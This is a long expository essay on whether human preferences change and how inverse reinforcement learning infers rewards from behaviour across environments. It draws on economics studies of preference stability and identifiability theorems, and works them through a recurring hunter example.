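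Food habits can affect how well people are nourished. *The Caloric Costs of Culture* (Atkin, 2016) compared people who had moved between Indian states with their neighbours who had not. The migrants got fewer calories for each rupee they spent on food, and they continued to favour the foods of their home state even where these were relatively expensive. The worst-affected households were those in which both husband and wife had migrated to a village whose prices didn't suit their tastes. With their neighbours' preferences, they would have consumed 7 per cent more calories. Even in poor households, migrants consumed 5.3 per cent fewer calories, according to MIT News. This is a serious loss for people close to malnutrition.

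Stigler and Becker could explain this without a difference in tastes. A family that has cooked rice for generations may make a good meal from it cheaply and a poor one from wheat. The result for couples in which both spouses migrated doesn't distinguish skill from tastes, because a local spouse would bring local recipes as well as local tastes. Data on what migrants order when someone else cooks would help. If they still paid extra for the food of their home state, a lack of cooking skill could not be the reason.

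A third possibility is that people have fixed tastes but don't know what they are. *Preference Discovery* uses the example of someone who underrates celeriac until they are induced to try it. Chapman and Gneezy (2024) distinguish such discoveries from acquired tastes, and both from habits, which can change motivation without necessarily changing preferences. Discovery doesn't fit the American shoppers very well. One tin is enough to find out what a soup tastes like, so discovery should not take decades unless people hardly ever try the other brand.

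The migrants are therefore good evidence that behaviour can depend on the past as well as on present circumstances, but they don't show whether to count the past's influence as capital or as taste. Because of this influence, a utility function fitted to the hunter's behaviour in the first year after the shop opened could be wrong about the twentieth, even if nothing else in his life changes.

### When to stop looking for a price

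If we can always describe a change of taste as a change in capital, the thesis may be too easy to defend. The editor of the journal that published Stigler and Becker's paper raised this worry in a 1976 letter, reproduced in Freedman (2016). The editor complained that the sections on addiction, habits and fads did not seem to produce any "conceptually refutable hypotheses", but thought the section on advertising was better. That section treats advertising as a way of convincing people that they will get more of a commodity from the same product, which surprisingly implies that firms may advertise more when they face more competition.

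In *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, Bradley objects that the assumptions needed to keep tastes fixed may be just as ad hoc as the changes of taste they replace. Stigler and Becker, for example, say that fashionable clothes produce social distinction, and less of it when everyone else has them. This explains why people in general keep changing what they wear. But if one man stops wearing shoulder pads and another doesn't, we have to suppose that they differ in how much distinction shoulder pads can give them, and we would probably infer this from what they wear.

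The objection has less force where we can observe the capital directly. We can test how well someone cooks, reads music or shoots. We can also check whether the supposed capital grows with practice and fades without it, as it should. Euphoric capital is harder to observe, though we could at least measure how strongly a user responds to a standard dose.

Strohmaier and Messerli have a different objection. Heroin acts on the brain, and if preferences are states of the brain, it would be surprising if heavy use changed none of the fundamental ones. They say the same of brain damage, pregnancy and growing up. Stigler and Becker could reply that the damage to the brain is the loss of euphoric capital. This explains tolerance reasonably well, but it is much less convincing for a pregnant woman who can no longer stand the smell of the coffee she used to love, since she doesn't seem to have become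 worse at making anything. But an economist who uses a utility function only to summarize choices can accept what we know about heroin's effects on the brain and still prefer the model with fixed tastes if it predicts better.

The claim that people share the same tastes is harder to defend than the claim that each person's tastes are stable. Stigler and Becker wrote that assuming differences in taste had never helped explain any significant behaviour, and thought a consistent version of their theory would not let people value the present more than the future. Eleven years later, Becker and Murphy explained who becomes addicted partly by differences in how heavily people discount the future. They point out that older people have a reason to discount the future because they have fewer years left, but this can't explain differences between people of the same age.

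The best argument for Stigler and Becker's approach is a practical one, that it keeps economists looking for other explanations when behavior changes. They call changes of taste a "convenient crutch" for economists whose analysis has broken down. If we had attributed the fall in smoking after 1964 to changing tastes, we might not have asked what smokers had learned. Strohmaier and Messerli accept this much, and recommend looking for such an explanation before concluding that a fundamental preference has changed, because that conclusion is so easy to reach.

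Suppose the hunter's enjoyment of a day in the woods has fallen from 1 to −5. Stigler and Becker would ask what has made enjoyment harder for him to produce. Perhaps the friend he used to hunt with has moved away, or his hearing has got worse and he can no longer follow the game. We could test these explanations by finding him a companion or a hearing aid. If nothing we try helps, we could still say that he has lost some unobservable hunting capital, but we could predict just as much by saying that he no longer likes hunting.

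## Learning preferences from behaviour in several environments

Before the shop opened, the hunter went out every day. A machine that copied this habit would keep hunting after the shop opened. Inverse reinforcement learning instead tries to work out which reward he was pursuing, so that the machine can predict what he will do when his options change. How well this works depends largely on how many environments the machine has seen him in.

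### From acts to rewards

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer describes an environment by listing its states, the acts possible in each state, and the probability that each act leads to each next state. The programmer also supplies a reward function and a discount factor γ, so that a reward one step later counts γ times as much. A rule that picks an act in every state is called a policy, and the computer looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

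In inverse reinforcement learning we know the environment and the policy but not the reward. The simplest version has five steps.

1. Describe the hunter's environment.
2. Record what he does in each state.
3. Take a candidate reward function and calculate the total reward he can expect from his policy.
4. Discard the candidate if he could get more by acting differently in any state.
5. Choose among the candidates that are left.

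Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed in 2000 that steps 3 and 4 come down to a set of linear inequalities. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write them as

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0, for every act a

Here R lists the reward of each state. Multiplying it by (I − γP_π)⁻¹ gives the total discounted reward he can expect from each state if he follows his policy π. P_π and P_a contain the probabilities of moving between states when he follows π and when he does *a* instead. The inequality therefore requires his acts to lead, on average, to states at least as good as those any other act would lead to.

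Many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. If a man found everything equally rewarding, hunting every day would be as good as anything else he could do, so a constant reward fits any behaviour. To choose among the remaining candidates, Ng and Russell suggested favouring rewards under which the person's acts are much better than the alternatives, while penalising large rewards.

### A taste for dinner or a taste for hunting

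Two reward functions explain the hunter's first year equally well. The "food" function gives him 10 for eating and −3 for hunting, the net penalty in his payoff table. The "hunting" function gives him 7 for hunting and nothing for eating.

| | Food function | Hunting function |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt, then eat | −3 + 10 = 7 | 7 + 0 = 7 |
| Stay at home hungry | 0 | 0 |
| Buy food at a price of 1, then eat | −1 + 10 = 9 | −1 + 0 = −1 |
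| What he does before the shop opens | Hunts | Hunts |
| What he does afterwards | Buys | Hunts |

Hunting beats staying at home by 7 under both functions, so the margin can't be used to choose between them. A penalty on the size of the rewards would favour the hunting function, whose two numbers have a total size of 7, over the food function, whose total is 13. A machine that had learned the hunting function would send him hunting even when the larder was full.

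We can tell which utility function the man has by opening the shop, because he stops hunting if he wants food. We can learn more by varying the price. Under the food function, as we saw, he goes back to hunting once the price rises above 3, while under the hunting function he hunts at any price.

We can infer how much the effort of hunting outweighs his enjoyment of it from the price at which he switches. We can't infer how much he values eating, because he eats either way. We also can't separate effort from enjoyment, since an effort of 4 with an enjoyment of 1 gives the same difference as an effort of 9 with an enjoyment of 6. To separate them, we need an environment that changes one without the other, such as the friend's offer of a lift on a day when dinner is already in the oven. If the lift removes most of the effort, a man with an enjoyment of 6 will give up much more to go than a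 man with an enjoyment of 1.

### How instrumental value gets into the reward

The two functions are closely related. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe several ways to change a reward function without changing which behaviour is best. One of these is potential shaping. We give every state *s* a number Φ(s), called its potential, and replace the reward for going from *s* to *s′* by act *a* with

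R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The person gains a state's potential on entering it and loses the same amount on leaving. Over a whole sequence of states, these gains and losses cancel, except for the potential of the starting state, which the person's acts can't affect. The totals for all policies therefore shift by the same amount, so their order stays the same.

Suppose the hunter starts the day hungry at home, gets meat, and eats it. This all happens in one day, so we can set γ to 1. We start from the food function and give the state "has meat" a potential of 10 and all other states a potential of 0. The reward for hunting becomes −3 + 10 = 7, and the reward for eating becomes 10 − 10 = 0. This is the hunting function, which rewards him for the meal when he gets the meat instead of when he eats it, so the instrumental value of hunting now looks like intrinsic value.

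The problem arises because the learner attached the advance reward to the act of hunting. If it had attached the reward to getting meat, buying would have earned it too, for a total of −1 + 10 = 9, and the learner would have correctly predicted that he buys. Skalse and Abate point out that when rewards depend only on the state and the act, shaping has to use the average potential of the states that the act leads to, and this average depends on the environment. A learner that has stored 7 as the reward for hunting will therefore predict wrongly if the game disappears, like the earlier observer who assigned utility to acts.

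More data from the same environment won't fully determine a person's reward function. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that behaviour in a single fixed environment identifies a reward function only up to potential shaping, and leaves the rewards of things that never happen there completely unidentified.

### Adding a second environment

Amin and Singh distinguish two reasons we can't identify a reward function. One is that its zero and unit are arbitrary, like those of any utility function. No experiment can remove this ambiguity, but it is harmless. The other is that we haven't seen the person in enough environments, which we can fix.

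For example, we could vary the hunter's chance of finding game, assuming he knows the odds. He hunts at 50 per cent, stays at home at 25 per cent, and hunts at 37.5 per cent. If we keep halving the interval, we approach 30 per cent, where he is indifferent. Ten trials locate this point to within about a tenth of a percentage point. The net disutility of hunting must therefore be 30 per cent of the value of eating. A man with the hunting function would hunt whatever the odds.

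Amin and Singh's algorithm does this for every state at once. It first finds the best and worst states by offering the agent choices between pairs of states. It then places every other state between them by the lottery method of Ramsey, von Neumann and Morgenstern. With *d* states and a permitted error of ε, the number of environments needed grows only in proportion to log(d/ε). The method works only if the agent always acts optimally and its reward depends only on the state. The experimenter must also see what the agent would do in every state and be able to make any action lead to any state. Amin and Singh consider this last ability unrealistic.

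Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask what we can learn from environments that we didn't design. They assume that people choose better acts more often, but not always. How often someone chooses an act then shows how much better it is than the alternatives. On a convenient scale, a man hunts on 88 per cent of days if hunting beats staying at home by 2, and on 99.9 per cent if it does so by 7.

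Suppose hunting has a reward of *h* and eating a reward of *e*. In woods full of game, the hunter's behaviour shows that *h* + *e* = 7, which fits both the food function and the hunting function. In woods where he finds game half the time, it shows that *h* + ½*e* = 2. Subtracting gives ½*e* = 5, so *e* is 10 and *h* is −3.

In general, each environment leaves one unknown number, the potential, for every state. With two environments and |S| states there are 2|S| unknowns, and the requirement that both environments have the same reward supplies the equations. Rolland and colleagues prove that we can recover the reward, up to a constant added everywhere, if and only if

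rank [I − γ₁T¹ₐ, I − γ₂T²ₐ] = 2|S| − 1

where T¹ₐ and T²ₐ are the tables of transition probabilities for act *a* in the two environments, and we stack the rows for all the acts on top of each other. The condition means that no potential shaping, except adding a constant, goes unnoticed in both environments. The researchers confirmed this on a grid of 100 squares where moves sometimes went astray, using two environments that differed only in how often this happened. It also worked to keep the environment the same and vary the discount factor, which would be like comparing a patient hunter with an impatient one.

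The condition can never hold if some feature of the world changes independently of everything else, as the weather does. The hunter may be happier in mild winters, but nothing he does affects the winter, so his behaviour can't reveal this preference. The preference matters for predicting what he will do only if he gets the chance to move to a warmer valley.

Rolland and colleagues tested a similar case by adding wind to a grid. They never fully recovered the reward, no matter how many experts they observed, but after observing four experts in different winds, they learned a reward that was good enough to find the best policy under a new wind. They also prove that a learned reward is guaranteed to work in a new environment if and only if observing experts there would add no information about the reward.

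Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of a few known features also helps. In a model of an investing firm, the researchers could not identify an arbitrary reward, but they recovered the exact reward when they assumed that it depended only on sales, remaining capital and investment. For the hunter, the features could be food, effort and enjoyment. If we leave out something he cares about, such as tradition, we are no longer guaranteed to recover his reward.

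### When environments are too similar

The rank condition holds even if the two environments barely differ. This is fine with perfect data, but *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that relying on the condition can lead to serious errors when observations are limited.

Suppose the hunter finds game 99 per cent of the time in the second woods. The advantage of hunting there over staying at home is −3 + 0.99 × 10 = 6.9. If we mistakenly measure it as 7, the two equations become *h* + *e* = 7 and *h* + 0.99*e* = 7, so *e* is 0 and *h* is 7. An error of 0.1 has led us to infer the hunting function instead of the food function.

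In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's example, the agent's actions have no effect on what happens in one environment and almost none in the other. A learner could conclude that the agent wants the exact opposite of what it wants, and the agent's behaviour would still look almost optimal in both. The mistake leads to poor results in a third environment, where the agent's actions do affect what happens.

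They therefore measure how different two environments are by an angle θ, which is zero when the rank condition fails. Suppose both people's behaviour is within a small amount δ of optimal under the learned reward. Then the policy that the learned reward recommends in any other environment falls short of the best one by at most

δ / (k × sin²(θ/2))

where *k* depends on the problem. When θ is small, halving it roughly quadruples this bound. The bound can also be very loose, because *k* may be tiny, especially when people look far ahead or hardly ever choose a worse act. It is easy to see why consistent people are hard to measure. To tell an advantage of 7 from one of 6, we would have to distinguish a man who hunts on 99.91 per cent of days from one who hunts on 99.75 per cent.

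One advantage of similar environments is that a reward learned in one works reasonably well in the other. Even a learner with the hunting function correctly predicts that the hunter will still go out if game becomes slightly scarcer. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a general version of this for rewards learned in a single environment. Their bound on the error grows as the new environment differs more from the original.

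### Why the theorems seem to disagree

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that, under all the standard models of behaviour, a reward learned in one environment may lead to the wrong policy in another, however slightly the two environments differ. The learned reward can be as far from the true one as their measure of distance between rewards allows.

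Their proof relies on rewards that depend on how an act turns out. Suppose the hunter has an 80 per cent chance of finding game. A day's hunting is worth 7 if he comes home with meat and −3 if he doesn't, so it is worth 5 on average. For an imaginary second hunter, coming home with meat is worth −1,000 and coming home empty-handed is worth 4,025. His average is also 5, so he behaves the same way. If the chance of game rises to 81 per cent, hunting becomes worth 5.1 to the real hunter but about −45 to the imaginary one, so he stays at home. With larger numbers, an even smaller change would have the same effect.

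The discount factor causes a similar problem. Potential shaping is harmless only if the potentials cancel, and they don't cancel if we learn the reward with one discount factor and use it with another.

The theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions.

| | What the learner observes | What the reward can depend on | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amin and Singh | Optimal behaviour in any environments it chooses | The state | It can recover the reward, apart from its units, to any accuracy |
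| Rolland and colleagues | Exact choice probabilities in two or more environments | The state and the act | It can recover the reward up to a constant if the rank condition holds |
| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour | A limited record from one or two environments | The state and the act, within fixed bounds | The reward works approximately, near one environment or anywhere after two different enough ones |
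| Skalse and Abate | Behaviour in one environment | The state, the act and the outcome, without limit | Nothing guarantees that the reward works elsewhere |

We could rule out the hypothesis that the man longs to come home empty-handed by refusing to consider rewards that large, or rewards that depend on the outcome. Skalse and Abate agree that the second restriction removes this problem, but only if the true reward doesn't depend on the outcome. A hunter might well be ashamed to come home with nothing, apart from going hungry. Watching him in a second environment would be safer. If he finds game half the time there and hunting is worth 2 on average, the averages from the two environments together imply that finding game is worth 7 and finding none is worth −3.

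The negative result is also about the worst case, and few people have preferences like the imaginary man's. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes how engineers have used rewards inferred from demonstrations to guide self-driving vehicles in environments that the demonstrations didn't cover.

### Choosing where to watch next

Some environments reveal much more about preferences than others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two grids with the same features but different layouts. A reward learned in one grid works in both, but a reward learned in the other can fail in the first, even if the learner gets unlimited feedback.

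Amin and Singh give the example of an agent that always takes the shortest path to a square *x*. We can't tell whether it also likes a square *y* that lies on the way. We can find out by building walls that leave *x* 11 steps away and *y* only 4. If the agent then goes to *y*, *y* must be rewarding too. With a discount factor of 0.8 per step, its reward must be at least 0.8⁷, or about 21 per cent, of the reward at *x*.

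They also tested a learner that chose its own mazes. In a grid of 100 squares, one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. Before each new maze, the learner searched for the one that would rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, whatever the agent did in it. After 25 mazes, its largest error on any square was about 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that chose mazes at random. With a single maze, the error was more than 5 even for the best maze they tried.

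Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend this approach to agents that don't always make the best choice. Their learner first tries each available environment to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly picks the environment that should most reduce the remaining uncertainty. They prove that, after the first phase, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of environments. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that how consistently the agent chooses is also known.

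In tests with 100 random mazes, a version of the method that skipped the first phase did as well with 20 demonstrations as a learner that went through the mazes in turn did with 100. This advantage disappeared when all the environments revealed the same information.

The learner often picked mazes in which the agent could not reach any goal. The agent wandered aimlessly in these, which showed that it didn't prefer any of the squares it could reach. Observing the hunter in woods without game might be just as informative, since he would have no meat to keep, just as if he were asked to give it all away.

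Villin and colleagues show that however well we choose among the available environments, some error remains if the new environment depends on parts of the reward that none of them reveal. For example, if every trip to the woods involves the same effort and the same enjoyment, we can't separate their effects on a person's choices by watching more trips.

### If the shop also changes his tastes

All these methods for combining environments assume that the reward stays the same across them. Rolland and colleagues suggest that we could watch one person in an environment that changes over time instead of several people in different environments, but they add that the reward must stay fixed. In the hunter's case, we want to find out whether it does.

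Suppose that hunting starts to bore him when the shop opens, so that his enjoyment falls from 1 to −5 and the net cost of hunting rises from 3 to 9. A learner that assumes a fixed reward infers from his behaviour before the shop opened that hunting and eating are together worth 7. Afterwards, he goes back to hunting only when the price of food rises above 9, so the learner infers that hunting costs him 9 and that eating must be worth 7 + 9 = 16.

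These two equations have a solution, so the error doesn't show, but the solution describes neither the old hunter nor the new one. If the shop closed, the learner would predict that hunting would be worth 7 to the hunter and that he would hunt on 99.9 per cent of days. In fact, hunting would be worth 1 to him, and he would hunt on about 73 per cent of days.

Another environment can expose the mistake. If the authorities ban hunting, the learner predicts that he will buy food until the price reaches 16, but he stops at 10. No fixed values for hunting and eating fit all three observations, so at least one assumption must be wrong. The wrong assumption may not be the one about his tastes, since he may have misread the price or believe something false about the food. Closing the shop again would also be useful because it repeats the first environment, where he should behave as he did before if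 his reward is fixed.

We should therefore watch him in more environments than the theorems require. The minimum number lets us calculate his reward if we assume it is fixed, and any extra ones let us test that assumption. When we watch him also matters. When the American shoppers moved to another state, most of the change in what they bought came at once and the rest took decades. If the hunter is similar, his choices in the first weeks with the shop will mostly reflect his new options, and his choices in later years will also reflect any effect the shop has had on his tastes.

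*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) allows the reward to change and analyses a learner that adjusts its estimate by steps of constant size. If the steps keep shrinking, the estimate will settle when the reward is fixed, but it becomes slow to adjust when the reward jumps. Constant steps let the learner keep up, but its estimate never quite settles.

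*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tries to recover the whole history of a changing reward. This is possible only with further assumptions, such as that the reward changes rarely. Without these assumptions, we could explain anything the hunter did by supposing that his reward function changed every morning.

### Inferring values from other values

We will never see the hunter in most of the environments that matter. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) proposes inferring some of a person's values from their other values. For example, we can be confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, although we have never seen how the cousin behaves around scorpions, because we assume that the cousin values health and we know that scorpions can harm it.

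De Font-Reaulx's main example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine because she wants to avoid the flu and believes that the vaccine will help. Inverse reinforcement learning might instead conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, just as a learner might conclude that the hunter likes hunting when he wants dinner. A learner that makes this mistake cannot predict what else Miriam would do to avoid the flu, or whether she would still want the vaccine if she were already immune.

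The proposal is to represent the value of an outcome *o* as its intrinsic value, r(o), plus the difference it makes to other things the person values:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Impact(*o*, *x*) is the probability of *x* if *o* happens minus the probability of *x* if *o* doesn't. Suppose a new rifle would raise the hunter's chance of eating tonight from 80 to 95 per cent. If eating is worth 10, the rifle's effect on eating is worth 0.15 × 10 = 1.5. Once the shop is open he eats either way, so this part of the rifle's value falls to 0. If he still wants the rifle, it must do something else for him, such as making hunting more fun. The sum must not count a benefit twice, for example as both having meat and being fed.

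According to de Font-Reaulx, researchers have overlooked this approach because a utility function records that Miriam values both the vaccine and her health, but not that she values the vaccine because it protects her health. As with the landowner's airspace, this is less of a problem if we assign utility only to a few basic outcomes and record the person's beliefs separately.

It is easier to infer what a person wants from her goals and beliefs than to infer her goals and beliefs from what she wants. If we know that Miriam wants to avoid the flu and trusts the vaccine, we can infer that she wants the vaccine. But if we know only that she wants the vaccine, we can't tell whether she cares about the flu or, say, her employer requires it. To choose between these explanations, we have to rely on what we already know about her and about people in general. The paper presents an argument but no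 experiments, so it doesn't show how well a machine could do this.

Nearly everyone wants to eat, so a learner given this general knowledge would favour the food function for the hunter before the shop opened. If he valued hunting for its own sake, the learner would be wrong, and would need to observe him hunting with a full larder to correct the error.

Using the method also requires knowing what a person believes, and those beliefs may be false. Someone may value smoking only because they think it does almost no harm. A machine could infer both the value and the mistake correctly, and de Font-Reaulx leaves open whether it should then help the person to smoke.

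## Telling a changed preference from noise and mistakes

As we saw, if hunting beats staying at home by 2, a hunter who sometimes picks the worse option hunts on 88 per cent of days. His choices on two random days will differ about one time in five (2 × 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.21), even though his preferences never changed. If hunting beat staying at home by 7, they would differ only about one time in 500. A reversal is therefore weak evidence of a changed preference when the options are close in value and much stronger evidence when they are far apart.

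Suppose a man who had lost his taste for hunting would still hunt on 12 per cent of days, and we initially think there is a 15 per cent chance that the hunter has lost his. One day at home raises the chance to 56 per cent, and a second raises it to about 90 per cent. The second day counts for as much as the first only if the days are independent. If a cold keeps him in bed all week, the seven days at home are not seven independent pieces of evidence.

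### What a repeated test can show

Researchers who study many people often use a test-retest correlation. They give the same people the same test twice and calculate how closely the two sets of scores are related. A correlation of 1 means people keep their places relative to one another, and 0 means the first score doesn't help predict the second.

If each score is a preference plus random error, then

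observed correlation = reliability × correlation between the true preferences

where reliability is the share of the differences between people's scores that isn't due to error. The correlation of 0.36 in the Danish study of risk aversion could therefore come from a precise test of people who changed a lot, or from an imprecise test of people who didn't change at all.

A third measurement helps, because error lowers the correlation equally whether the tests are a week or ten years apart, while lasting changes lower it more as time passes. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, used a model based on this idea to study tests of people's attitudes to risk. We can write it as

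correlation after *t* years = reliability × (1 − c + c × sᵗ)

where *c* is the share of the real differences between people that is open to change, and *s* is how much of that share carries over from one year to the next. With a reliability of 0.6, *c* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.8, the correlation is 0.54 after one year and 0.33 after ten, and it never falls below 0.3.

With this method, a mood that comes and goes within a day looks like error, and someone who misunderstands a question the same way every time appears to have a stable preference. The correlation also can't detect a change that is the same for everyone. If everyone's enjoyment of hunting fell by 6 points, the correlation would still be 1.

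### Risk, patience and trust

Bagaïni and colleagues' data cover 358 measures and 579,114 people. Reliability averaged 0.61 for questions about how willing people are to take risks, but only 0.25 for behavioural tasks such as choosing between lotteries. With a reliability of 0.25, people's results in two rounds of the same task should correlate at about 0.25 even if nobody's attitude to risk has changed.

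Different measures also correlate weakly with one another, at 0.17 on average. If a man says this year that he likes taking risks and next year picks the safe lottery, the discrepancy may come from using two different tests rather than from a change in his preferences.

*Stability of Experimental and Survey Measures of Risk, Time, and Social Preferences* (Chuang and Schechter, 2015) collects test-retest correlations from earlier studies, most of them based on experiments. Time preferences are how people trade off money now against money later, and social preferences include generosity and trust.

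| Preferences | Correlations in all studies | Correlations in samples of at least 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | −0.38 to 0.68 | 0.13 to 0.55 |
| Time | 0.004 to 0.75 | 0.09 to 0.68 |
| Social | −0.15 to 0.69 | 0.12 to 0.28 (one study) |

The true figures may be lower, because researchers who find no correlation are less likely to write up their results and journals are less likely to accept them. The correlations were no lower over long gaps than over short ones, which suggests that much of the instability is error.

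Chuang and Schechter also followed households in rural Paraguay. They asked the same questions about imaginary lotteries in 2007 and 2009, and the correlation between the two sets of answers was −0.06 among the 49 people who answered both times. For questions about waiting for money, it was 0.43. Answers about how many people in the village they trusted had a correlation of 0.44 over eight years, though only 39 people answered both times.

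One of the lottery questions offered a choice between 50,000 guaraníes for certain and an even chance of 50,000 or 100,000. Nobody could lose by choosing the lottery, yet 19 per cent of people in 2007 and 27 per cent in 2009 chose the certain sum, even after a second explanation. If equally many people chose the lottery by guessing, 38 per cent did not understand the question in 2007 and 54 per cent did not in 2009. The correlation stayed close to zero when the researchers left out those who had chosen the certain sum, but the sample still included anyone who had guessed the lottery.

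Errors can also bias the average. In most tests of risk-taking, random choices look like a taste for risk, according to *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* (2022). But on the Paraguayan questions, a person who tossed a coin each time would look very cautious, because every lottery was worth more on average than the certain sum and the questions stopped at the first refusal. People who merely got better at the test would then seem to have become more willing to take risks.

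Schildberg-Hörisch (2018), in *Are Risk Preferences Stable?*, concludes that risk preferences are moderately stable, but not stable enough to support the standard economic assumption that they never change. The article proposes a definition from personality psychology, under which a trait is stable if people largely keep their rank relative to others, even if everyone's level shifts. This definition suits research on populations, but it doesn't help much with the hunter, who could remain the keenest in his village while everyone there, including him, lost interest in hunting.

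### After a recession or a flood

If preferences change, we would expect to see it after a disaster or an economic crisis. In 2011 the economists Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel found in survey data that people who had experienced economic shocks were less willing to take risks, according to a review by Chuang and Schechter. The review also includes a study of 666 Italian investors, who became more averse to risk after the financial crisis. But changes in the investors' individual circumstances did not explain which of them became more cautious.

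People can become more cautious without any change in their utility function. Suppose someone's utility is the logarithm of their total income, and they must choose between 40 for certain and a lottery with an even chance of 100 or 10. They prefer the certain sum if the square of the total income it gives them is more than the product of the lottery's two possible totals. If their other income is 100, they take the lottery, because 140² = 19,600 is less than 200 × 110 = 22,000. If a recession cuts their other income to 10, they take the certain sum, because 50² = 2,500 is more than 110 × 20 = 2,200.

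A study of low-income Americans shows one way to check whether a preference has changed. People were more impatient in choices about money before payday than after it. But they were no more impatient in choices that didn't involve money, and their risk-taking was no different. The researchers concluded that people were probably just short of cash before payday.

Studies disagree about whether disasters make people more or less averse to risk. Of the studies of earthquakes, floods and similar events that Chuang and Schechter list, five found an increase in risk aversion, six found a decrease, and two found no effect or an inconsistent one. Studies of conflict also disagree. A field experiment in Burundi found that violence made people less averse to risk, less patient and more altruistic, while a study of displaced people in Colombia found that it made them more averse to risk.

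Most of these researchers measured preferences only after the event and had trouble finding a comparison group. People who stay in a flooded valley may always have been bolder than those who leave. Studies that also measure preferences before the event are better, such as a five-year study of 384 people in rural Thailand, who became more averse to risk after droughts, floods and business failures. Chuang and Schechter also had earlier measurements in Paraguay but found no clear effect of lost income, theft or illness on attitudes to risk, though their test was so noisy that it could easily have missed one.

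### Who should get the kidney

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, studied moral preferences over a much shorter period. They asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, such as the years of life they would gain, how much they used to drink and how many children depended on them. Each session had 60 of these choices, and six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. The researchers analysed 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions, over up to two weeks.

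When shown the same pair of patients repeatedly, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, depending on the pair. They were least consistent when each patient had several advantages over the other. They were also less consistent when they took longer to answer, or when their choices seemed to depend on more of the patients' features.

Keswani and colleagues conclude that the changes are not just random noise, because they are related to how people think. But a person with fixed preferences who chooses with some random error, like the hunter, will also reverse close decisions more often. The figures also combine repeats from the same session with repeats from different days. Comparing the two would help separate noise from changed views, since moral views are unlikely to change much within a session.

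The researchers found some better evidence of change by fitting a simple statistical model to predict each person's choices in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed, though the relationship was weak (a correlation of −0.12). The most consistent people also came to rely on fewer features. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired and stopped reading the rest. We can't tell which from their choices alone, so the researchers recommend also asking people for their reasons.

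The instability made people harder to predict. When the researchers trained a separate neural network on each person's answers, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least consistent group than for the most consistent. For a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers, the difference was 5 points. In three of four tests, the neural networks for the least consistent group also became less accurate as more questions passed after training. Constant random error would lower accuracy from the start, but it wouldn't make accuracy keep falling. The decline suggests that something was changing, though people may just have been getting tired.

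### Three explanations of the same hunter

So far we have treated mistakes as random. But people also make systematic mistakes, and *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that these cause a deeper problem. It describes a person as a reward function and a "planner", the procedure that turns rewards into behaviour. We see only the behaviour, and any reward function fits it if we choose a suitable planner.

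Here are three pairings that fit the hunter.

| | Value of hunting, buying and staying at home | How he decides | What would be best for him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | 7, 9, 0 | He picks the highest number | Buying food |
| Perfectly anti-rational | −7, −9, 0 | He picks the lowest number | Staying at home hungry |
| Indifferent | 0, 0, 0 | He buys if the shop is open and hunts if it isn't, whatever the numbers | Nothing makes any difference |

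Watching a man in more environments doesn't show whether he is rational or anti-rational, because the anti-rational man has the opposite rewards and tries to minimize them, so he does exactly what the rational man does everywhere. The theorems about learning rewards from several environments avoid this problem by assuming that we know how people choose.

It is also unsafe to assume that the man is fully rational. Suppose he goes hunting the day after the shop opens because he hasn't heard about it. If we model him as fully rational and ignore his beliefs, we have to conclude that he wanted to hunt that day. We can make anyone look fully rational by assigning a reward of 1 to whatever they do in each situation and 0 to everything else, but then we treat every mistake as something they wanted.

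When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pairing's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and argue as follows.

1. Any pairing that fits the hunter lets us work out his behaviour by running the planner on the rewards. So no pairing can be much simpler than a description of the behaviour itself.
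2. We can build all three extreme pairings from a description of his behaviour with a few extra lines of code. For the indifferent man, the planner is just the list of what he does. The extreme pairings are therefore about as simple as any pairing can be.
3. A sensible pairing also has to record which of his acts are mistakes, and how bad they are. This takes a lot of extra information. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine.
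4. Given a sensible pairing, we can reverse both the rewards and the planner at almost no cost. So simplicity can't even tell us whether the man wants dinner or wants to avoid it.

The first, second and fourth steps hold in any programming language that can express these operations briefly. The third is an informal argument, and one could object that the shortest description of the hunter's behaviour may well mention his wants. But even then the extreme pairings would be only slightly longer, because a program could work out his behaviour from his wants and then discard the wants. The sensible pairing would be slightly shorter than the extreme ones at best, and its opposite would still be almost as short.

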